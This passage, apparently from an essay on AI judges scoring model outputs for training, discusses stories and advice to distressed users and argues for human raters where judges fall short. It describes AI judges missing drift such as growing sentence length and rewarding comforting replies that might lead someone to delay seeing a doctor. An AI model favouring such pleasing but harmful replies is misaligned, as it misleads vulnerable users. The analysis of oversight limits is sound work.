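Stories are harder to audit because the auditor needs pairs of equal quality, and general readers barely agree about quality. An AI judge can reasonably check for clichés or characters whose names change halfway through. Rubrics fitted to expert writing let it judge more, but they failed to detect the growth in sentence length described earlier. People from the intended audience should make the overall choice, unless the developer doesn't mind the stories becoming more alike. In that case, leaving the overall choice to the AI judge does little harm.

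Advice to a distressed user does badly on all four questions. Another example from Pan and colleagues compares two reasonable replies, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. Which is better may depend on things the judge can't see, such as whether the person has anyone to call. A comforting reply could earn a high rating and still lead someone to put off seeing a doctor. Finding a bias toward such replies would mean following people for weeks, and a second AI judge reading the same words would miss it too. People with clinical experience should decide which replies training rewards. An AI judge can still check for specific omissions, such as a reply that doesn't mention emergency help when the user describes immediate danger.
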